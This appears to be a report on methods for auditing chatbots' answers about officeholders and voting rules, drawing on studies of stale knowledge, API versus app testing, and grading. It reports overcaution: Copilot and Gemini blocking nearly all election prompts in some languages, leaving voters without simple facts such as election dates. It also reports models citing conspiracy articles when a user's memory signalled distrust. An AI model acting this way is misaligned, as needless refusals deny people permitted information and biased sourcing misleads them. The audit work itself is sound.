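Llama 2, with a training cutoff of September 2022, gave an obsolete-current answer when asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024. It named Tom Wolf, whom Josh Shapiro had replaced in January 2023. Because the handover came after the cutoff, only a search or a newer model could have supplied the right name. In an anachronism, the handover came before the cutoff, and the training data may well have included it.

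Telling the three outdated classes apart requires a model's cutoff date, and companies often give only an approximate one. An audit of public chatbots can simply separate answers that name a former holder from those that name someone who never held the office. It also needs a category for correct answers about offices that have changed hands. The five classes above don't include these answers, but chatbots that search the web often give them.

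The researchers also looked for warning signs of an outdated answer. They scored how well signals separated facts that had changed since the cutoff from facts that had not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Signals based on the model's uncertainty, its consistency or signs of a false answer averaged between 0.49 and 0.56. Of the stale-recall answers, 31 percent had less uncertainty than the median correct answer. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations did far better, scoring 0.80 to 0.93. Outside auditors can't see these activations in ChatGPT or Claude, but the companies could use a signal like this to decide when their chatbots should search.

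Anyone can use a simpler method, which estimates the risk from how often an office has changed hands before:

chance of a change = 1 − e^(−ρt)

Here ρ is the number of changes per year before the cutoff and t is the number of years since the cutoff. For an office that changes hands every four years on average, ρ is 0.25. Two years after the cutoff, the chance of a change is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 percent. In a simulation where only a fifth of the questions could be checked, this formula found 49 percent of the outdated answers and the classifier found 63 percent. For elected offices, an auditor should be able to do better than the formula by using election and inauguration dates, because the formula treats a change as equally likely at any time, whereas most new governors take office in the January after an election.

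Elbadry and colleagues kept only years in which a single person held the office throughout. This guarantees one correct answer, but it removes nearly every year with a handover. The test therefore omits the first weeks of a new official's term, when an outdated answer is probably most likely.

### When the model has learned both names

A chatbot may name a former official even though its training data included the successor. Hossain and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens, using 8,746 handovers between 2010 and 2024. They tested four open models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. None had web search or the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. The researchers calculated how probable each model made the old name and the new name as the answer to a question, rather than grading written replies.

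A handover counted as a conflict if it met three conditions:

- With a plain question, the old name scored higher.
- With a question that began "As of" and a date in the new holder's term, the new name scored higher.
- With the dated question, the new name had an average probability of at least about 5 percent per token (a word or part of a word), which ruled out names the model had barely learned.

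The former officeholder's name scored higher than the successor's on the plain question for 53 to 54 percent of all handovers. Among the handovers that met the third condition, 4.1 to 10.3 percent were conflicts, depending on the model. In every model, the conflict rate was highest for heads of state, at up to 23.5 percent.

In the conflict cases, putting a short date phrase before the question moved the new name ahead 61 to 81 percent of the time. An instruction to give the current, most up-to-date answer did so only 15 to 42 percent of the time. This difference is useful to know when writing instructions for a chatbot, because the two approaches might seem equivalent.

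The 61 to 81 percent figure covers only conflicts, which the researchers selected partly because a similar dated question brought out the new name, so it does not show that a date would fix most outdated answers. Llama 3.1 had the most conflicts, 596, about an eighth of the handovers for which it scored the old name higher. In the rest, the new name scored too low or a date did not put it ahead. The scores also differ from what a user would read. When the models wrote freely, they often produced no name, and no method brought out the new one consistently.

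### A reform with a built-in control

Recent commercial models show a similar pattern in their written answers, though the evidence is about places, not people. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished its districts and replaced about 10,000 local units, here called wards, with 3,321. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) turned the official conversion tables into 7,995 test items, such as which province a ward belongs to. The wards and provinces that the reform left unchanged serve as a control to separate outdated knowledge from general ignorance of Vietnamese geography.

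The researchers tested 67 models without web search, from small open ones to GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. They counted a model as having learned about the reform if it gave the new province for at least half of a set of affected wards when the question mentioned the reform. At least 20 models passed. When the question simply asked about an old address, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province at most 11 percent of the time. Adding "as of" and a recent month to the question raised the figure to 100 percent for six of the 20, but to only 20 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5.

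The position of the date made a large difference. In a follow-up test on 80 addresses with step-by-step reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68 to 100 percent of answers when the system prompt (the chatbot's standing instructions) included today's date. Putting the date at the start of the question worked better for nearly every model. With the date there and reasoning on, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. Phan and Nguyen planned these comparisons after seeing their main results and ran each one once, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern.

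An auditor of officeholder answers should ask "Who is the governor of Alaska?" rather than "As of December 2026, who is the governor of Alaska?" Few voters would include the date, and including it probably makes the question easier for the chatbot. The auditor can add a dated version as a separate test. If the chatbot gives the right name only when the question includes the date, it had learned the name or could find it.

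Adding a date to a question can also make answers less accurate. On the control set of unchanged wards, the accuracy of two models, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, fell by 18 to 21 percentage points when the question included a date, and they often placed the wards in a neighbouring province. A test that covered only changed places would have shown only the improvement from adding a date. Models can score well on unchanged places without knowing about the reform. Seven small models that had not learned about it correctly answered about 73 to 91 percent of the items on untouched places, but at most 1 percent of those on wards whose name and province had both changed.

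Some of the tests imitated retrieval by supplying passages from before and after the reform. Even with both, the seven small models gave outdated answers 14 to 30 percent of the time. Five models that had learned about the reform did so at most 5 percent of the time, though they also differed from the others in size or maker. Copilot's answer about Pope Francis looks like the same failure, since it mixed old and new information and put the old name at the top.

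The Vietnamese percentages should not be applied to questions about officeholders, because "Who is the governor?" lacks an ambiguity that the Vietnamese questions have. A question that mentions an abolished district can be read as a question about the old map, and Phan and Nguyen think some Claude models read it that way.

### Measures for an officeholder test

Before collecting answers, the auditor decides which offices count as changed. Elbadry and colleagues used each model's own knowledge cutoff, which suits research on learned knowledge. For public chatbots, a fixed window is more practical. For example, the auditor could include every office whose current holder started within the past 12 months, then test all the chatbots on the same list without having to guess their cutoffs.

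In a hypothetical test, a chatbot must name the holders of 200 offices, 40 of which changed hands in the past year. It is right about all 160 unchanged offices and 30 of the 40 that changed. Of its 10 wrong answers, eight name a former holder and two name people who never held the office.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 190 of 200 | 95% |
| Accuracy on unchanged offices | 160 of 160 | 100% |
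| Accuracy on changed offices | 30 of 40 | 75% |
| Share of errors that name a former holder | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Accuracy 0 to 30 days after the change | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Accuracy 31 to 180 days after the change | 11 of 14 | 79% |
| Accuracy 181 to 365 days after the change | 15 of 16 | 94% |

The 95 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a chatbot whose information was a year out of date would score 80 percent on the same test by repeating last year's names. It would get every changed office wrong. For a voter with a new representative, the most useful figure is the 75 percent accuracy on changed offices, or the 40 percent accuracy during the first month after a change.

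The share of errors that name a former officeholder helps show why the chatbot gets answers wrong. If the share is 80 percent, most errors come from outdated information, which better retrieval might fix. If it is 10 percent, the chatbot is mostly making up names or confusing one place with another. The auditor should print the counts beside this share, because 8 of 10 errors and 80 of 100 errors give the same percentage. Non-answers count in the denominator of the accuracy figures but not as errors, so the auditor reports them on a separate line.

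Comparing accuracy by days since the change can mislead if the groups contain different kinds of office. The recent changes might involve county treasurers and the older ones governors, who get far more coverage. Asking about the same offices a week, a month and three months after each handover avoids this problem and shows how long each chatbot takes to catch up. The groups are also small. One more right answer among the 10 most recent changes would raise that group's accuracy by 10 percentage points, so it helps to report a confidence interval.

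Software that searches replies for names needs a rule for replies that contain two names. "Brandt left in January and Cole is now governor" is correct, but a program that takes the first name it finds will mark it as outdated. Phan and Nguyen had this problem with replies that named both the old and the new province. Their software's grades matched those of human graders on 92 to 93 percent of a sample, and most of the mismatches involved such replies. They found many of these replies from Claude models, which often gave the old province first and then explained the change. A person should read every reply that names two holders.

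### Vacant, acting, shared and disputed offices

The Wikidata tests leave out most of the awkward cases, such as vacant offices, but an audit for voters has to include them. From April 21 to May 8, 2025, the correct answer to "Who is the Pope?" was that there was none. A chatbot that named Francis on May 1 was giving an outdated answer, even though he had no successor yet.

Someone may also be doing the job without holding the title. When a US cabinet secretary leaves, federal law lets an acting official run the department, usually for up to 210 days. The reference answer should include that person's name and the word "acting". Accepting a reply without "acting" is reasonable because it still identifies the right person to write to, but a reply that names the departed secretary is outdated.

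When more than one person holds the same office, the auditor has to decide how many names make a full answer. Every US state has two senators, and each of Arizona's 30 legislative districts elects two state representatives. If an Arizona voter asks "Who is my state representative?" and gets one correct name, the reply is incomplete, because the voter may want to contact both. If one of the two seats has just changed hands, it is best to treat each seat as a separate office, so that the auditor doesn't have to mark a reply with one current and one former member as simply right or wrong.

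Few offices are disputed, and many apparent disputes are about an election rather than who currently serves. After the 2024 election for a seat on North Carolina's Supreme Court, the losing candidate, Jefferson Griffin, challenged the result for six months. Allison Riggs, who already held the seat, stayed on the court throughout, so the answer to "Who holds this seat?" never changed. In Venezuela, the presidency itself was disputed in 2019, when Nicolás Maduro controlled the government but the United States recognised Juan Guaidó as interim president. In such cases, the reference answer should identify who exercises the powers of the office and who else claims it, and the auditor should leave the question out of the error rate.

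### Between the election and taking office

Another error occurs in the weeks after an election, when a chatbot names the winner too soon. After November 3, 2026, news stories about the winners quickly outnumbered stories about the members they would replace. A chatbot that searches the web could easily answer "Who is my representative?" with a winner's name. That answer would be wrong until January 3, and a person who needed help from a congressional office would write to someone who couldn't yet provide it. The auditor should count these premature names separately, because grouping them with invented names would hide the cause.

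Start dates differ by office. Alaska's new governor takes office on December 7, 2026, and California's on January 4, 2027. The winner of a special election may start much sooner or may have to wait. Adelita Grijalva won a special election for an Arizona House seat on September 23, 2025, but the House did not swear her in until November 12, so the seat stayed vacant for those 50 days. She succeeded her late father, Raúl Grijalva, so a grader would also need a first name to tell a correct answer from an outdated one.

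Anyone who builds the reference list from Wikidata after an election but before the winners take office should filter by start date. Volunteers may enter a winner soon after the count, with a start date in January, and a query without the filter would return that person as the current holder.

Re-elected members also provide a natural control, like the untouched wards in Vietnam, because they keep their seats on the same day that new members take theirs. An auditor could ask about all 435 House seats in late October, early December and mid-January. The December answers would show how often chatbots name winners before they take office, and the January answers would show how often they still name departed members.

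New district maps complicate the December round in Texas and California. Voters there chose representatives in November under the maps adopted in 2025, but the members elected under the old maps serve until January 3. In December, a voter whose address falls in a different district under the new map is still represented by the member from the old one. An address lookup that already uses the new map can lead a chatbot to name the wrong member, even if its list of officeholders is correct.

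## Collecting answers as a voter would see them

Two auditors who ask the same chatbot the same question on the same day can get different answers if one types it into the free app in Phoenix and the other sends it from a script in Boston with web search off. Voters see the app's answers, so an auditor who collects answers another way needs evidence that the difference doesn't matter. Recent experiments suggest that it often does matter.

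### The public app or the API

Most large audits use the API because a script can send thousands of questions overnight and save every reply. Testing through the chat window is slower, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, calls it difficult and costly. ISD used APIs for five of the six models it tested. Meta had no comparable API, so ISD's analysts typed each question into the Meta AI chatbot, used a VPN to appear to be in the right state, and reset the chatbot's memory after every question. ISD warns that Meta's results are therefore not directly comparable with the others.

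Companies object that API tests don't show what the public sees. In February 2024, the AI Democracy Projects reported many wrong answers from five models it had tested through APIs, and a Meta spokesman called the findings meaningless for this reason. The objection has some basis, because a public app adds standing instructions, filters and election features that the API may lack. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that voting information from Democracy Works was now available in ChatGPT in the United States. A programmer who queries the same model through the API won't necessarily get that information. States United notes that Claude's app responds to election questions with a banner that sends users to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service. An API test would miss the banner even if the reply's text were identical. ISD lists this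 problem among the limitations of its own research.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of the objection. The researchers took questions from nine standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, bias and flattery, and sent each one to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini five times through both the public websites and the APIs, within seconds of each other. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and results were slightly more consistent from run to run. They then tried to make the API behave like the website by adding publicly circulated copies of the companies' standing instructions and by changing the settings for randomness and reasoning, but none of these changes reliably closed the gap.

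The companies are therefore right that API scores don't carry over to their apps, but on these tests the apps usually did worse. This result may not hold for voting questions, because Wang and colleagues turned web search off where they could, and none of their tests would have triggered an election feature. They also had to match each app to its API model by name, because companies don't disclose exactly which model produces each reply.

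With search on, ChatGPT and the API differ most in the pages they cite. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 health questions to GPT-5.4 three times through each route. For each pair of answers, they divided the number of pages that both cited by the number that either cited. This overlap was about 17 to 18 percent for two answers from the same route and 11 percent for one from each. The clinical concepts in the answers varied much less, overlapping by 62 percent within a route and 59 percent between routes on the same measure. If the same holds for election questions, an API test is a better guide to the facts that voters read than to the sources they see.

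No fixed correction can convert an API result into an app result. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), a study of how strongly chatbots validate pseudo-science, gave Grok's API a score of 75 in February 2026, while 13 of 15 replies from the website scored 0. Three months earlier, the website had scored 71. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on the website than through the API, at 36 compared with 15.

An auditor who wants to describe what voters see should collect the main results from the public app. If there are too many questions for that, the auditor can ask them all through the API, ask the app a random sample of them on the same days, and publish the app and API error rates for that sample. Wang and colleagues have released a tool that makes this easier by typing questions into the chatbots' websites. They limited it to 150 questions every three hours to stay within the companies' limits. At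 that pace, the 400 prompts that ISD gave each model would take about eight hours.

### Search, subscription, place and history

The simplest rule is to leave web search on the app's default setting. Forcing a search on every question probably makes the chatbot look more accurate than it would be for voters, and turning search off tests only what the model learned in training. Even when search is available, the model may not use it. In ISD's audit, only a third of the answers that cited no sources were complete and accurate, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. ISD thinks the models had probably not searched in these cases. The lack of a search may not fully explain these results, since models may skip searching more often on some questions than on others.

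Most voters use free versions, so an audit of what voters see should start there. ISD tested the models that each company offered free by default. The models with the most expensive answers gave the most complete ones. Completeness ranged from 51 percent for DeepSeek, at under 2 cents an answer, to 86 percent for GPT-5.5, at about 18 cents. ISD concludes that people who don't pay for premium models are more likely to get bad guidance. The data can't support this, because GPT-5.5 was free to users and ISD tested no paid versions. A fair test would put the same questions to one company's free and paid versions on the same day.

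Location matters most when the question doesn't name a state. An app may infer the state from the user's internet address, so a voter in Ohio who types "registration deadline" could get Ohio's date, while an auditor's script on a server in Virginia gets Virginia's. Naming the state removes most of this problem but makes the question easier than many that voters really ask. An auditor can ask both versions from inside the state. For questions about polling places, the county also matters.

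Account history is harder to imitate because chatbots can save facts about a user and use them in later conversations, and a new account has none. Hagar (2026) measured the effect of such saved facts in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* using TRACE, a free software framework for auditing AI agents (models that can use tools such as web search). TRACE lets a researcher change one part of the software around a model, such as its instructions, tools or memory, and keep the rest the same.

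Hagar asked six OpenAI and Anthropic models five questions about the 2026 midterms, with the same ten search results available each time. Some runs included a memory about the user, one or two sentences long. A memory that the user liked a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. With a memory that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing a false claim or conspiracy theory in 54 percent of answers, up from 24 percent. The three OpenAI models never cited such an article.

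These results show that memory can change an answer's sources, but Hagar didn't measure whether the answers became less accurate, and TRACE doesn't reproduce any company's app. None of the five questions asked for a deadline or a rule, and such questions leave less room to tailor the answer to the user. It makes sense to use fresh accounts for the main test and repeat part of it with a few accounts that have a realistic history.

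In nearly all audits, the auditor asks a question and doesn't follow up. ISD points out that real users add context and ask follow-up questions. A follow-up such as "Do I need to bring anything?" can draw out details missing from the first answer. But if a voter in the invented state whose deadline moved to October 5 replies, "I thought it was October 19," the chatbot might abandon its correct answer and agree. An auditor can test this by writing the follow-ups in advance, using the same ones for every chatbot, and grading the first answer separately from the last. Each unrelated question needs a new chat, because earlier answers can influence later ones.

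### How many times to ask

Chatbots choose words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. ISD asked each question once and describes its results as a snapshot. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, recommend asking each question 15 to 25 times, based on their own preliminary research.

Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong deadline one time in five. If the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all miss the error is 0.8ⁿ:

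| Runs | Chance of never seeing the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 15 | 4% |
| 25 | 0.4% |

An auditor who plans to collect 1,000 answers can ask about 1,000 facts once each or 50 facts 20 times each. Covering more facts gives a better estimate of the overall error rate, while more repeats show how reliably a chatbot answers a single question where a mistake would be dangerous. A reasonable compromise is to ask most questions once or twice and to ask 20 times about each of a few deadlines and required steps, chosen before seeing any answers.

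The order of the runs can also distort comparisons. If an auditor tests the free version on Monday and the paid version on Thursday, any improvement from an update on Wednesday will look like a benefit of the paid version. Randomizing the order, which TRACE can do automatically, makes this mistake less likely.

### The States United study

States United tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search answers twice. In September and October 2025, three researchers collected 497 answers, 216 from Google and 281 from ChatGPT, about Arizona, Michigan, Nevada, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. They asked only how to register and when the primary and general elections were. In January and February 2026, two researchers collected 402 answers, of which 19 concerned no particular state and the rest were about Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania. They repeated the first three questions and added others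 about polling places, voting by mail, candidates, swing states and how officials count results.

In the first round, 6.9 percent of Google's answers and 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's contained a factual error (about 15 and 23 answers, respectively). In the second round, the researchers found none. States United calls this real progress, and some of it probably is, since both companies had updated their products. But the second round left out three states and added new questions, so the rates aren't directly comparable. If Nevada, North Carolina and Wisconsin produced many of the early errors, dropping them would have lowered the rate even if the chatbots hadn't improved. Comparing only the three original questions in the three states common to both rounds would show how much these changes matter. Even with no errors in a few hundred answers, the true error rate could still be above zero.

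One of the correct answers changed while the researchers were collecting responses, because Arizona's new primary date became law on February 6. The zero is right only if no response from that day on gave the old date, August 4.

The second round is more informative about what the answers left out. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in 39.4 percent of its answers, and Google's written summaries did so in 55.6 percent. When the question was where to find the closest polling place, the figures were 88 percent for ChatGPT and 100 percent for Google. On all the other questions together, they were 34 and 50 percent.

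Candidate lists were the weakest point:

| Office | Incomplete lists, ChatGPT | Incomplete lists, Google summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Governor | 88.9% | 44.4% |
| Attorney general | 35.7% | 42.9% |
| Secretary of state | 28.6% | 42.9% |

For governor, every list for Arizona was incomplete, compared with 78 percent for Michigan and 44 percent for Pennsylvania. These figures are consistent with incomplete lists in 16 of 18 ChatGPT answers and 4 of 9 Google summaries. With so few summaries, one or two different answers would change Google's rate considerably, but ChatGPT's lists were incomplete too often for chance to explain it.

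The sources help explain the gaps. Of the 3,481 links in the second round, 42 percent led to state and local government sites and 12.3 percent to Wikipedia. The Wikipedia links were concentrated in answers about candidates, and ChatGPT's answers on governor races averaged between five and six of them each. Almost no answers about candidates from either product linked directly to a state election site.

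#### Google's switch to bare links

Around February 2, 2026, partway through the second round, Google began to answer election questions with a list of links and no written summary. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts, but voters shouldn’t rely on it* places the change between the two rounds, but States United's dates put it within the second. Summaries came back on some days in February before disappearing again, and in spot checks, Google still showed them for other topics.

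| Measure | Written summaries | Bare links |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 224.5 words (January 28 to 30) | 9 words |
| Average number of links | 3.7 | 9.6 |
| Mentions the official state election site | 55.6% | 0% |
| Factual errors | None found | No statement to check |
| Completeness | Graded | Not graded in the same way |

The switch affected nearly every result for Google. A list of links states no facts, so it can't contain a factual error, and each one in the sample helps keep the error rate at zero. Under the definitions used here, it is a non-answer and should be counted separately. The fall in mentions from 55.6 percent to 0, by contrast, exaggerates the loss. States United counted no mentions because the lists had no text recommending a site, but those from private browsing sessions contained an average of 1.6 links to state government pages. A voter could still reach an official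 page but had to work out which link to choose.

States United asked Google's AI why the format had changed. The reply mentioned accuracy, fewer invented facts, publishers' concerns and making AI search more profitable. A chatbot's explanation of its maker's decisions is weak evidence of the real reasons, so an auditor who wants to know them should ask the company.

The switch also prevented a full test of whether account history affects answers. States United had prepared a Google account with a history of visits to many websites sceptical of recent election results, to compare with a private browsing session. All 79 answers from that account came after the switch and contained only links. The links were similar in both conditions, with 0.8 links per answer to mixed or unreliable sources for the sceptical account and 0.7 for the private session. This doesn't show whether the account's history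 would have changed a written summary. Collecting answers from the account and the private session on the same days from the start would have saved at least part of the comparison.

### Asking the same questions for months

A test that runs for one week can't show whether that week was typical. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues put a fixed set of questions to 12 models almost every day from July 23 to November 12, 2024. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, for a total of 12,606 prompts. One version was the plain question, and the other 21 added text such as "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning". The study cost about $33,500, on top of $11,300 in free credits from OpenAI and Google.

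The design helps narrow down why an answer changed. Some questions, such as how the election process works, had answers that the campaign should not affect. Others, such as which candidate voters trusted on the economy, had answers that could change with the news. The researchers also asked 32 questions about mathematics, medicine and general knowledge each week. If only the election answers change, the cause is probably the news or an election safeguard. If the mathematics answers change too, the company has probably updated the whole model. Eight of the models had no web search, so news could affect their answers only if the company changed something.

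To compare thousands of long answers, Cen and colleagues turned each one into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They then measured how far each day's answer was from the model's average answer to that question:

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u is the list for one answer and v is the average list. A distance of 0 means the two point in the same direction, and 1 means they have nothing in common by this measure.

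Three sudden shifts stood out, on September 3, September 24 and October 2. The October shift appeared in GPT-4o when OpenAI replaced the May version of the model with the August one. Cen and colleagues could not explain the other two. The September 3 shift affected several Claude and GPT models at once, and two rival companies are unlikely to have changed their models on the same day. The version of Perplexity's model used in the study also changed that day, so a change in the researchers' software is a possible cause. Researchers could settle such questions by keeping a dated log of every edit to the collection script.

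Answers also varied from day to day without any lasting shift, even in models that had no web search and ran at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness. Auditors therefore need repeated runs even at a low temperature.

The distance shows that an answer changed, not whether it was right. Before September 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet said in one answer that Kamala Harris was "not currently the Democratic nominee". Afterwards it said that she and Trump had not been confirmed as the nominees. Harris had won the nomination on August 5, so both answers were wrong by September 3. An audit of civic facts should keep the daily schedule and the control questions, but grade each answer against that day's reference answer.

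Two other choices limit what we can learn about voters from the study. Cen and colleagues used APIs because the chatbots limited the number of questions and the researchers would have needed new accounts every day to keep past chats from affecting the answers. To save money, they also cut off replies after 128 tokens. Some models with web search reached that limit before giving an answer, which made their replies look more alike than they were.

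Metaxa and Engler want permanent monitoring of this kind, and run a project called AI Watchman that asks models about hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature debated a bill on abortion medication, AI Watchman recorded more refusals from GPT-5 on abortion. A week later the rate was back to normal. The cause is unknown, but an auditor who tested only that week would have got an unusual result.

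The LLM Election Observatory is an ongoing project that collects chatbots' answers about the 2026 midterms. Hagar took the five questions for the TRACE experiment from it. Two of them closely follow the wording of the 2024 study, which could allow comparisons between elections. The five are mostly about election fraud, candidates and likely winners, so judging by this sample, the Observatory is more useful for studying sources and political slant than for checking voting rules.

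Collecting answers about civic facts once a week is probably enough while the rules are stable. When a law takes effect or a court issues a decision, the auditor should also collect answers about the affected facts every day, starting the day before if the date is known. The auditor can then measure how many days each chatbot takes to start giving the updated answer.

### Refusals in different languages

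The language of a question can determine whether a voter gets an answer. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, studied this for the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. They looked for cases where a chatbot blocked its own answer and displayed a stock message such as "Looks like I can't respond to this topic." They used the chatbots' public websites, mostly from the Netherlands.

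Software entered 100 election prompts into Microsoft's Copilot twice in each of ten languages, for a total of 2,000. Copilot blocked 93 percent of the English prompts about the European election but only 23 percent of the Greek ones. For the US election, it blocked 96 percent in English and 20 percent in German. The researchers tested Gemini and ChatGPT by hand with 100 prompts in five languages. Gemini blocked 98 percent, while ChatGPT blocked very few.

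Twenty of the Copilot prompts came in matched pairs that differed only in the election they named. In Dutch, Copilot blocked 45 percent of the US versions and 25 percent of the European ones, so Dutch speakers had fewer safeguards when they asked about the election they could vote in.

Three months later, Stanusch and colleagues retested 50 of the European prompts in four languages. They discovered, only by chance, that Copilot's refusal rate had fallen from 90 to 30 percent in English and from 80 to 28 percent in Polish. They ran the retest by hand but had used software for the main Copilot test, so the change of method may account for some of the drop, though it is unlikely to account for all 60 points in English.

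Stanusch and colleagues would rather have chatbots refuse consistently than risk giving false information. But that policy leaves a voter who only wants to know the date of the election without an answer. An error rate alone doesn't show this problem, because a chatbot that refuses nearly everything makes almost no mistakes. Auditors should test each language that many local voters speak and report non-answers alongside errors for each one.

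### The record to keep for each answer

Nobody can go back and ask last month's chatbot another question, so whatever the auditor fails to save is gone. Each answer needs its own record:

| Item | What to save |
|---|---|
| Time | Date, time and time zone |
| Product | App, website or API, and whether free or paid |
| Version | The model name on the screen; for an API, the name requested and the name returned |
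| Settings | Search, memory, reasoning mode and login status; for an API, also the standing instructions and temperature |
| Place | The state and county in the question, and the location the chatbot could detect |
| Question | Exact wording, language, earlier messages in the chat, and the number of the run |
| Full text | The whole reply and a screenshot |
| Sources | Every link in order, with a saved copy of each page |
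| Search | Yes, no or unknown, and the search terms if the chatbot shows them |

A screenshot is worth taking because copied text can leave things out. When Pu and colleagues used ChatGPT's copy button with GPT-5.4, it copied only the final answer, without a short introduction that users saw on the screen. Copied text would also omit Claude's election banner. For an API, Hagar records both model names because a company can change the model behind a name.

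It is often hard to tell from an app whether the chatbot searched. Links in a reply usually mean that it did, but it may also search without showing any, so a reply without links is best recorded as "unknown". Searches are easier to track through an API, and ISD's software automatically logged whether each model had searched.

Failed attempts also belong in the record. Cen and colleagues' software retried up to three times after an error, or up to five times for models with search. This is reasonable when the researchers' own connection caused the error. But if the chatbot itself shows the error message, a voter gets no answer, and an auditor who retries until it answers will overstate the chatbot's reliability.

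## Grading answers about voting rules

A question about who holds an office can be answered with a name, but a reply about a voting rule may run to several paragraphs. It can give the correct deadline, leave out the identification a voter has to bring, and add a requirement that the legislature repealed two years ago. If graders can only pass or fail the reply, one will pass it for the deadline and another will fail it for the repealed requirement. The error rate then depends on the grader. The error rate also doesn't show whether the chatbot used old information, made something up or left something out.

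### Five grades

ISD sorted the answers to its ordinary voter questions into five grades:

| Grade | What the answer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | Gives current, correct information that covers the question, and points to an official source where the voter needs specifics | The right deadline, with a link to the county's lookup page |
| Incomplete | Gets the core right, but a voter who follows it could miss a deadline, have a ballot rejected or be turned away | No mention of provisional ballots for a voter who forgets their ID |
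| Outdated | Presents an earlier election's arrangements or a recently changed law as current | Arizona's primary is on August 4 |
| Inaccurate | Contradicts the reference answer, treats a conditional outcome as automatic, or invents a requirement, deadline, document or contact | Election day is November 4, 2026 |
| Declined | Does not answer | "I can't discuss elections." |

These grades closely match the terms used in this report. However, the second grade is called "ambiguous, hedging, or incomplete", so a grader can mark a reply down for being unsure. Yet ISD also criticises chatbots for sounding too certain about rules that are conditional or have recently changed. A reply that gives a deadline and warns that a pending lawsuit may change it is hedging, but the warning is good advice if the lawsuit exists. Graders need an instruction to penalise doubt only when the law is settled.

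One solution is to record warnings separately. AlgorithmWatch's *In the run-up to the German federal state elections* describes a scale with the categories refusal, inaccurate, incomplete and "caution". The "caution" category covers replies that add a warning, such as advice to consult other sources, even if the reply is accurate. The grader then doesn't have to decide whether the warning made the answer better or worse.

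### Grading one answer step by step

One of ISD's questions asks what documents a voter needs when applying for an absentee ballot in Minnesota. Here is an invented reply:

> You don't need to send any documents. The application asks for your Minnesota driver's licence number or the last four digits of your Social Security number. When you fill in the ballot, a registered Minnesota voter or a notary must sign as your witness.

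A grader could work through it like this:

1. **Split the reply into claims.** There are three: no documents, one of two numbers, and a particular kind of witness.
2. **Compare each claim with the reference answer.** The first two are correct. The third was correct until Minnesota changed its law in 2024 to let any US citizen aged 18 or over be the witness, so it is outdated.
3. **Look for missing items.** People who have neither number can say so on the application. The reply leaves this out, and such a person might conclude that they can't apply. If the auditor listed this item in advance as necessary, the reply is also incomplete.
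4. **Choose the grade.** The reply has two faults but gets only one grade. The simplest rule is to give the more serious one, so the grade is "outdated".
5. **Record the possible harm separately.** A voter who follows the old witness rule still casts a valid ballot, because the new rule accepts everyone the old one did. But a Minnesotan spending the autumn in Florida may not know another registered Minnesota voter there, and may give up.

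The voter in this example didn't ask about witnesses, but the mistake should still count because the voter will read it and may act on it. Some of the inaccurate answers in ISD's audit answered the question correctly but made a false statement about something else. If the third sentence had said that any adult citizen could be the witness, the answer's only fault would have been the missing item. If it had said that the witness must be a relative, the grade would have been "inaccurate", because that was never the rule.

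### Results of the audit

ISD collected its answers in June 2026 and published the results on September 3. It asked six models 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading questions for each of ten states, in both English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. Of these, 1,800 were replies to ordinary questions, half in each language.

In English, 71 percent of the replies to ordinary questions were accurate and complete, and 29 percent had a fault. Sixteen percent were incomplete, and ISD puts outdated and inaccurate replies at 12 percent, 6 percent each (the parts don't add up to 29 because of rounding). These categories cover nearly all the replies, so almost none can have been refusals.

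| Model | Company | Accurate and complete, English | Accurate and complete, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 84% | 60 to 64% |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 66% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 64% | 50% |
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 63% | 40% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 61% | 38% |

The Spanish figures for Gemini, Grok and Claude are their English figures minus the drops that ISD reports. Gemini's is a range because ISD says only that its drop was more than 20 points. Each English percentage is based on 150 answers. In English, the four lowest-scoring models are within about eight answers of one another, so their order means little, but the gap between them and the top two is much larger.

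Models with similar totals had different faults. About 30 of DeepSeek's English answers (a fifth) were outdated, more than half of all the outdated English answers in the audit. DeepSeek gave election dates from 2024 15 times and treated 2025 as the current election year in 36 answers. Claude gave 2024 dates nine times. Muse Spark twice put election day on November 4, a day late. Several models also suggested that anyone may return another voter's ballot, which is a crime in some states.

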